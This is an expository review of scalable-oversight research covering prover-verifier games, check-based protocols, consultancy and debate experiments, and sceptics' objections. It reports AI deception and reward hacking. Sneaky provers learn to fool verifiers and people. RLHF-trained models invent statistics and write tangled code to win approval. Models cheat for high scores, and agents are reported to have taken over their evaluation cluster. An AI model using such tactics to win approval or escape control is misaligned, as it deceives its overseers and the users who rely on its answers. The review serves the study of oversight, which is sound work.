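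A model can also learn to write solutions that are easy to check, though this might need special training. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding only the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

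Their remedy was the prover-verifier game. Every round starts from the same original prover and verifier, and only the verifier's training data changes, because it includes solutions by earlier provers, half of them right and half wrong. In the main experiment, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convinced the verifier as much as the helpful prover's right ones did. Sneaky provers needed more training to reach that point in later rounds, and separately trained sneaky provers also took longer to fool later verifiers.

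The reward that worked best departed from the theory, in which a solution must above all fit the prover's role. When Kirchner and colleagues applied that rule strictly, training went worse. They suspect that the two provers adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about correctness. The better reward gave a flat penalty to any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average for that problem, and depended on the role only for solutions above average.

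The verifier also had to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

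By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, even though the prover now solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because a single text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof in this experiment. Later work therefore gives those jobs to a separate solver and translator.

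The sneaky prover also improved. Its early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones might have a single wrong step, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. Contractors became worse at spotting these errors as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. Solutions that fool a small model therefore seem to fool people too, so the training that makes the helpful prover easier to check also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to create hard examples for critics.

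The experiment covers only one fairly easy set of problems. When the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, as RLAIF does, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors were no better at judging the solutions.

### Teaching a weaker model

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had a strong teacher model explain questions to a weaker student model, which then answered them. The teacher could explain only a fixed share of the questions. Its explanations improved the student's accuracy, and improved it more when the teacher first estimated which questions an explanation would help with and tailored the wording to that student. The student also did better on later questions without explanations.

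A teacher that set out to mislead could reduce the student's accuracy to chance. The gain from an honest teacher therefore doesn't show that the student was checking what it read. If the student could tell good explanations from bad ones, it could have ignored the misleading teacher and done no worse than it did alone.

### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

Zhang and colleagues try to keep the decision from depending on the reader's trust. The model may explain as much as it likes, but its explanations count only if they lead to a check that a false claim would have a known chance of failing. In their example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organiser then picks requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant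 entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random check has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing a violation, whatever the model replies.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. In the schedule example it is 1 − 1/*J*. People make mistakes, so let *c* be the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

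$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

The reviewer also chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of approving a false claim. A running score starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ.

Suppose the claim is that two large tables of numbers multiply to give a third. A standard randomised test, Freivalds' check, misses a wrong product at most half the time, so *q* is 0.5. With δ at 5%, the score has to reach 20 for the claim to be accepted. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the score doubles with each passed check. It is 16 after four checks and 32 after five, so the claim is accepted after five. If the reviewer carries out only nine checks in ten correctly, each passed check multiplies the score by about 1.82. The score is then 19.9 after five checks, so this reviewer needs a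 sixth.

The guarantee holds because a false claim cannot raise the score on average. It passes with probability at most *q̄*. Passing multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, and failing reduces it to zero. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked, and the reviewer does not need to assume that the model is honest.

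Each additional check makes it more likely that a true claim will be wrongly rejected. If the model gives an adequate reply 99% of the time and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 50% chance of passing six checks. If the reviewer is right 99% of the time, five checks are enough and the guaranteed chance is about 90%. Some claims would take far too long to check. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that reaching the 5% target would take more than 300 passed checks.

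The theorem takes *q* and *c* as given, and *c* is hard to establish. It must hold at every point in the conversation, not just on average, even after a model has given accurate records in a deliberately confusing layout. No one has yet tried the protocol with human reviewers. Many questions also have no list of requirements to draw from.

Zhang and colleagues also report what happens when a weaker model questions a stronger one freely, without the scoring rule. In their first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer against a smaller model, Haiku accepted it 9% of the time. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test in many subjects, Haiku accepted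 wrong first answers more often than right ones (32% against 25%). A stronger pair did better on the same questions. With GPT-5.5 answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones.

### Resolving disagreements together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties reach agreement instead of ruling between them. Two strong models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After up to five turns, a weak judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

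They tested the method on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only the 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer throughout. As a further comparison, they ran double consultancy, in which the two models argued separately and the judge read both arguments.

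| How the judge decided | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, judge and models, and in 11 after Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model started out right about half the time. Debate scored poorly, since one of the two answers was always right and random guessing between them would have scored 50%. Direct answering scored even lower because the judge had to choose among all the options.

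However, the judge contributed very little to the new method's success. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly reflects how often the models agreed on the correct answer. When they agreed on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge accepted it. The models' confidence was little help in spotting these cases, because a model that switched to a wrong answer, or kept one, was often highly confident. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than the new method, perhaps because those judges could learn something from the conflict.

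Jiang and colleagues prove that Disagreement Resolution beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence matches their accuracy. The proof assumes that the judge almost always accepts an agreed answer and that a judge with no ability chooses between rival answers at random. They concede that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both Disagreement Resolution and debate. So the experiment is good evidence that cooperation improves the answers of models that are trying to be right, but weak evidence about oversight, because two models that shared an error or a motive to deceive could agree on a wrong answer.

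### Which consultancy is a fair comparison

Roger argues in *Open consultancy* that using assigned consultancy as a baseline makes debate look better than it is. Suppose the judge in the dice problem hears only one side. The best case for 1/11 would lead it to give that answer a probability of 0.9, and the best case for 1/6 would lead it to give that answer 0.7. If the consultant's side is assigned at random, the judge believes either answer and is right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that the best cases for correct answers usually raise its probability above 0.7. An open consultant, which chooses its side, will argue for 1/11 because the reward is 0.9 rather than 0.7, and will be right every time even if it isn't trying to be truthful.

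Roger also describes cases in which an open consultant could do better than a pair of debaters, such as a long calculation whose result nobody can predict. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to show the calculation, because half the time the result would contradict that side. An open consultant can finish the calculation and then choose which answer to defend. When he proposed the method in 2024, Roger gave trained open consultancy a 70% chance of beating debate on a standard set of questions about long stories. The consultants that Kenton and colleagues used had not been trained to be convincing, so he regards their experiment as a reasonable but different test.

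If a false answer is easier to defend, the same incentive favours the falsehood. With 0.7 for the truth and 0.9 for the falsehood, an open consultant learns to argue for the falsehood every time, while an assigned one still leaves the judge right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knows a question is like this should toss a coin instead of consulting the model, but it is hard to know which questions these are.

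Khan, who led the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, thinks this situation will be common because non-experts will struggle to tell truth from lies after hearing only one side. He says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who read either alone might accept it. A judge who read both would see each argument answer the other and have to choose between them. On his view, an argument's persuasiveness depends on whether the judge hears a reply, so a comparison that treats persuasiveness as fixed leaves out what debate adds. Roger agrees that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very capable models, but thinks only experiments can show when and on which tasks.

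### What a lone explainer leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that a model explaining its own answer also chooses what to leave out, so its explanation can mislead even if every sentence is true. When Michael and colleagues ran consultancies with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Asking the model to criticise itself may not help. Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model could describe the flaws it detected. They had it choose the best of several summaries, once by its own yes-or-no verdicts on whether each was flawed and once by the severity of the faults it described, counting only faults that people accepted as valid. The model chose better summaries when it used the yes-or-no verdicts, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. These models could apparently detect problems that they did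 not put into words, even though nobody had trained them to hide anything.

A separate critic does better here. Most critiques in the summary experiment were about missing content, which a reader of the summary alone would not notice. But that critic had the whole passage and no reason to protect the summary. A critic that shared the explainer's aims might not mention the omission, and its silence would look like approval to a judge who did not know what was missing.

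Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for explanation without an opponent, because their protocol doesn't let the model choose what the reviewer checks. The organiser reviewing its work draws checks at random from a list written before the conversation, and a reply without the necessary records fails. The organiser can also follow up anything suspicious, but a fixed share of the checks must stay random. If that share is half, each passed check provides about half as much evidence as it would if all were random. The protocol depends on the list being complete. An organiser can list every way a schedule might clash, but a patient reading a model's summary of the research on a drug has no list of the trials it should mention. To learn about a missing trial, the patient needs a second source that knows the research as well as the model does and has a reason to mention it.

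## The case against relying on persuasion

For the patient, the second source would in practice be another AI model, and its training would reward it for what the patient came to believe. Sceptics start from this point. Whether a model argues alone, answers a critic or faces a rival, a less able judge decides how well it did, so training favours whatever that judge accepts. Their argument has four steps:

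1. Debate, critique and explanation all reward what convinces the judge.
2. What convinces the judge and what is true come apart when a capable model optimises hard for winning approval.
3. The gap is hardest to see where the judge is weakest, which is where people need oversight most.
4. Good results on questions with known answers are therefore no licence to trust the method on questions that nobody can check.

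Supporters of debate accept that it rewards persuasion, since Irving and colleagues deliberately made the judge's verdict the reward. (The protocol by Zhang and colleagues is a partial exception, because only passed checks count.) Supporters think an able opponent makes the true answer the more convincing one, but sceptics doubt that this happens reliably. Sceptics need not conclude that these methods fail. They can agree that debate has helped the judge in every experiment so far and still refuse to rely on it for anything important.

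### How optimisation separates approval from truth

Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong solutions. If a model submits the first wrong solution it writes, it has a 10% chance of approval. If it instead privately drafts 22 versions, each with an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one would pass is about 90%. A model that has learned to predict the judge will submit that one, even though the judge is as good as before at spotting ordinary wrong solutions. Reinforcement learning runs a slower version of this search by strengthening whatever the judge approved.

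Irving, the lead proposer of debate, described the same effect in Go in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once roughly a 1-dan amateur, said his own play got worse when he gave weak players large handicaps too often.

Debate only partly solves the problem of training against a fixed opponent. In self-play the opponent improves along with the model, but the judge usually stays the same. This does no harm in Go, where the rules determine the winner however skilled the players become. A judge checking a line of arithmetic is similarly hard to fool, but one deciding which side seems better informed is more like a weak opponent, whose mistakes the debaters can learn to exploit.

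There is some evidence that current models exploit whatever scores them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent both RLHF and debate, gave a series of lectures in late 2026. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, present training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Whether this also happens in debate training, where it would take the form of judge hacking, is a separate question.

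### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the second step on people. Earlier studies of misleading models had usually told the model to deceive or trained it on bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues used ordinary training with feedback and looked for unintended deception. Khan, Perez and Bowman worked on both this study and the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues.

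The experiments used two tasks. In one, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. Both models were small, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments from the experiments by Khan and colleagues. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' replies. For the programs, a pilot study had shown that people checking code wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the model being trained was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. This crude measure had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63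 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Then 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The last column below covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
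|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at either task. In the first row, the judges were wrong more often than chance after training. Lower effort doesn't explain this, since the judges used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after training, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people.

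Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models improved, and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the models could improve at the task, but the reward for approval pushed them towards sounding right instead.

This result counts against open consultancy, which the question-answering set-up closely resembles. Roger hoped that such training would push a model towards the truth. It did not do so here, but a seven-billion-parameter model often doesn't know the right answer, and a stronger one might have found it easier to be honest.

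The methods the trained models used to persuade people suggest how much an opponent would have helped. When answering questions, the models invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and stopped contradicting themselves partway through an argument. On programming problems, they wrote code too tangled for human judges to follow, so the judges relied on a few tests, which the wrong programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

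An opponent who had read the passage could expose an invented statistic, and a rival programmer could supply an input that breaks the program. Debate should be best at catching errors like these, but none of the judges heard from an opponent. Debate is less certain to catch the subtle causal fallacies that the trained models also produced. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested aids such as debate on such misleading errors. Their judges were also rushed, since few people can read 5,000 tokens properly in three minutes. The study is strong evidence against relying on a hurried judge who reads one argument, but it didn't test how that judge would do after hearing an opponent as well.

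### Machines against expert persuaders

A second body of evidence concerns how persuasive AI has become in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that included members of the UK AI Security Institute, describes four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament.

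The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In a follow-up, the experts still lost after getting a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments.

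The coached experts matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from giving people more information, faster.

If the information was accurate, the AI won in the way supporters of debate would want, by having more true things to say. But people can check only so many claims a minute, and a persuader who makes claims faster than that can slip in false ones with little risk of being caught. The experiments measured how far people changed their minds, which could be towards the truth or away from it.

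These results matter for debate mainly because they show that a human expert answering an AI in free-flowing text would probably lose even when right, so a safety plan should not depend on people to rebut the AI. Two copies of the same AI would write equally fast, and the usual word limits stop either from overwhelming the judge with facts. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against letting an AI talk to a person alone, with no length limit, than against a debate between equals.

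### Why developers might not notice

Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between approval and truth only because people without time limits had already answered the questions and a full set of tests could check the programs. Without those checks, they would have seen only rising approval, which looks like progress. Developers who read a few outputs to see whether training has worked are human judges too, and could be misled in the same way. Asking judges how sure they were would not have revealed the problem, because after training they also accepted more of the question-answering model's wrong arguments with 100% confidence.

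Wen and colleagues tried to detect deception with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. On a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training, their best probe did little better than chance. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, at spotting bad behaviour that trainers had deliberately planted in a model.

In debate experiments too, lies that a model was instructed to tell may be easier to catch than errors that training has made persuasive to the judge.

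Irving gives an example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new kind of task. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot that the team had trained to answer factual questions without racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horrible poems about racism. He doesn't expect better models to avoid this problem, and he thinks going beyond human ability could be a bigger change than adding poetry, since all the evidence so far comes from tasks that people can more or less supervise.

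Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). Singh reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that Hubinger wrote in 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people).

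Taken strictly, the fourth step of the argument would rule out trusting any method beyond the cases already tested. That is too strict, because engineers routinely trust methods on untested cases when they understand why the methods work. Sandwiching, in which non-experts use a method on tasks that experts grade afterwards, tries to build this kind of trust gradually. The sceptic needs a reason to think that something important changes between the questions experts can grade and those they can't. If a model exploits its judge, that is such a reason, because the model gains the most from the exploit where experts can't grade its answers.

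### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known pessimist about AI alignment. In August 2026 he debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution. The LessWrong user gustaf published the text in November (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). The two men began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and showed how much they disagreed by how high they held a hand. Yudkowsky went first, saying that aligning superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution hopes to make a difference, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

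Yudkowsky's pessimism extends beyond any one protocol. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), he and his MIRI colleagues argue that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it with anything like current methods should be expected to end in human extinction. They call for an aggressive policy response.

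In the book he wrote with Nate Soares, he applies this to the hope that AI will help with the work. He argues that an AI of human ability could not solve the problem, and that an AI able to solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, so nobody should trust it until the problem is solved. Scalable oversight is a plan for getting help from models step by step, so on this view it fails at the step where the help starts to matter. Critics reply that the helpers need not be geniuses, only trustworthy enough to carry out long research tasks.

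Irving accepts much of this case. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," he told 80,000 Hours. He said that obfuscated arguments threaten every known method of scalable oversight, including critique and RLAIF, and that the problem has no good solution. He also thinks today's experiments are poor evidence about superintelligence, because models' back-and-forth arguments break down after a few turns, while people can debate for hours. He expects superintelligence within two or three years and says now is the right time to slow down. He says the leading companies' strategy is to train models to have good character, have them help supervise themselves, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will.

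Irving rejects the idea that the problem is out of reach. If a model is close enough to good behaviour when it begins to help supervise its successors, each generation might bring the next closer to it. If the model is too far off, or if the training method has no good end point, the same process makes things worse. Irving wants research that can tell these cases apart before anyone builds the system. He proposes small experiments that deliberately include an obstacle expected at superhuman level, and mathematical models of training in which one can prove that one method fails and another succeeds. Developers would then try the successful method at full scale. Resolution is pursuing six areas, including scalable oversight and complexity theory, and needs only a few to succeed.

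He also wants AI to do much of the theory, because a computer can check a proof. This partly answers Yudkowsky's dilemma, since nobody has to trust an AI whose proof can be checked. But the proof still depends on its assumptions, and a proof checker cannot judge whether a mathematical model of training resembles real training. Neither man claims that present methods are known to be enough. They disagree about whether this kind of research could produce an adequate method in the time available.

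Another objection is that a model that plans ahead to win debates may realise it could take control of the computer that records the verdict instead of arguing. An opponent's rebuttal is no defence against that. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has answered that a system could be very capable without searching so widely for ways to win, much as people argue without plotting to seize the venue, though he put the chance of disaster in his own hopeful scenario at 30% to 50%. In one incident that Christiano analyses, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did take over the cluster of computers running their evaluation.

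### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements are about facts that experiments or proofs can help to settle.

- Is a judge more accurate after hearing two rivals than after reading one explanation or a list of faults? Supporters of debate say yes. Those who prefer critique expect it to deliver most of the benefit with less to read. Sceptics suspect that any gain comes from quotations and other evidence the judge can check, and would shrink without them.
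- How does the benefit change as the debaters pull further ahead of the judge? The case for debate needs it to survive a large gap.
- When the judge already believes something false, can a good argument dislodge it, or will the debater who flatters the belief win?
- Can an honest debater find the flaw in any false argument that an equally able opponent can construct? If not, the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails for some questions, and someone has to say which.
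- When training rewards debaters for winning, does the judge's accuracy rise with their skill or fall? Wen and colleagues showed people being misled more often by a model with no opponent. Sceptics expect the same with one, only more slowly.
- Does a model that argues honestly in front of a judge behave honestly elsewhere? Debate could pass every test above and leave this one open.

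## Does debate make a weaker judge more accurate?

Researchers can test part of the case for debate without training any model. They have people or already trained models argue in front of a judge, then compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy using other methods. If debate helps, the experiment still doesn't show what would happen once models are trained to win. A failure is more informative, because a judge who learns nothing from a debate can't give useful rewards in training.

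### When only the debaters have read the text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. On the hardest questions, people who read the whole text get the answer right, but people with 45 seconds to skim it usually don't. For each question, the experimenters kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses scores 50% on average.

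For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for an answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three short passages quoted from the text. Each question got one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a right answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded to choose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

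The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the copied passages, or the story with the passages and both arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted hurried readers and had also struck careful readers as the most plausible alternative. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added, and 71.7% with the passages and the arguments.

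So the passages helped the judges, but the arguments did not. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and some after finding them misleading. The writers had also worked separately and did not respond to each other's arguments, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need rebuttals to work.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid ten writers to rebut existing arguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 candidate judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw only the story and passages from it were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who also read the opening arguments and 72.2% for those who read the rebuttals as well. These differences were not statistically significant. In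 another version, the pay scheme encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. They were then wrong about equally often with arguments (13.3%) and without (13.7%). Two raters gave the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing probably doesn't explain the results.

In both studies, the comparison group could skim the story and already had the key passages for each side. The studies therefore measured what arguments add to evidence the judge can already see, and the arguments did not make these judges more accurate.

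Michael and colleagues recruited better debaters and let judges see only the arguments and the excerpts quoted from the story. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges nearly always began close to even odds between the answers. They picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser defended an answer assigned at random. Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest possible accuracy is about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key.

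Most of the harm in consultancy came from skilled lying. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges also took longer to decide, averaging four rounds compared with 2.7 in debate, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did. Each extra round lowered the judge's score. On average, judges of human consultancies would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% probability at the start.

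Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 lied poorly, and judges did better when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). An opponent adds little if the consultant's lies are already easy to spot. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

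The ten-point gain with human debaters is not strong evidence on its own. Its p-value is 0.04, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The calculation also treats sessions as independent, although many shared a story or a question. The debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June, and the group of participants changed in between.

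Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models as debaters and found that debate clearly improved the judges' accuracy, probably because they worked harder on making the models persuasive. In their strongest version, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument. Another copy of the model, which like the judge had not seen the story, estimated how likely each draft was to persuade the judge, and the highest-rated draft went into the debate. The judges were several language models and 21 people, who worked through 47 questions.

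| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with full access. Human judges' confidence also tracked their accuracy fairly well. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and on those they were right 94% of the time.

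Khan and colleagues then compared 20 debaters of differing skill, built from four language models with varying amounts of selection among drafts. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. This matches the strongest prediction made in favor of debate. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, so choosing among drafts mainly helped consultants defending wrong ones.

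Parts of this set-up favoured the honest debater. Software marked every genuine quotation, so a liar could not pass off an invented scene as part of the story. The models also sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, though Khan and colleagues reduced this by always using the most plausible wrong answer. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also optimises for winning much less strongly than training a model to win.

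### When the judge can see everything

Before settling on stories, Khan and colleagues tried debate on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten public tests than the best of the methods in which GPT-4 answered alone. GPT-4 debaters also did not make a weaker judge, Claude 2, more accurate. Khan and colleagues thought the judge was too poor at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with better models.

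Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a much larger scale, with 128 questions from each of nine sets. For three sets, they hid a text from the judge. For five, they hid nothing, and the questions covered school maths with solutions in code, formal logic, popular misconceptions, academic subjects and graduate-level science. The ninth set combined text with images. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

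Debate made judges more accurate than assigned consultancy did on every kind of question, but assigned consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Direct answering was a stronger baseline. When the text was hidden from the judges, debate improved on direct answering for all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but all four were more accurate when they could read the text themselves.

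When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro perhaps did worse because it was as able as the debaters and had little to learn from them. Of the two judges in between, which are the informative cases, GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). The difference was also not significant on the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. With several comparisons, the one gain could be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate has a small benefit or none when the judge can see everything.

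Kenton and colleagues examined transcripts where the strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 that were logic problems, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winning argument, but the judge had not used this information. Telling judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think a weak judge may then rely on its own reasoning and disregard the better reasoning in the transcript. They also note that developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

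The results look better for debate when the strong model chooses which answer to defend. On the visible questions, judges were about equally accurate after open debate, where an opponent argues for the other answer, and open consultancy, where there is no opponent. But Kenton and colleagues found that judges were much better at rejecting the strong model's errors after a debate, and a little worse at accepting its correct answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the strong model is right on 80 questions out of 100. After consultancy, the judge accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. After debate, it accepts 68 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 80 times either way, but a developer who trained the model on the consultancy verdicts would reward twice as many wrong answers.

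On the questions with hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate, presumably because a consultant who has read the text is usually right.

### A critic who is free to agree

By 2026 researchers could run the same kind of test with far stronger models. Elasky and colleagues used proposer-critic debate on two sets of problems whose answers a computer can check. The first was 976 competitive programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a suite of hidden tests. The second was the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid without error.

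Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model write a solution. A critic, which was another copy of that model, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The two then exchanged two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The main comparison was open consultancy, which has no critic. Every format used the same solutions, so any difference in the judge's score came from what else it read. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which is low for a judge that approves everything.

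The experiments covered five pairs of models. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

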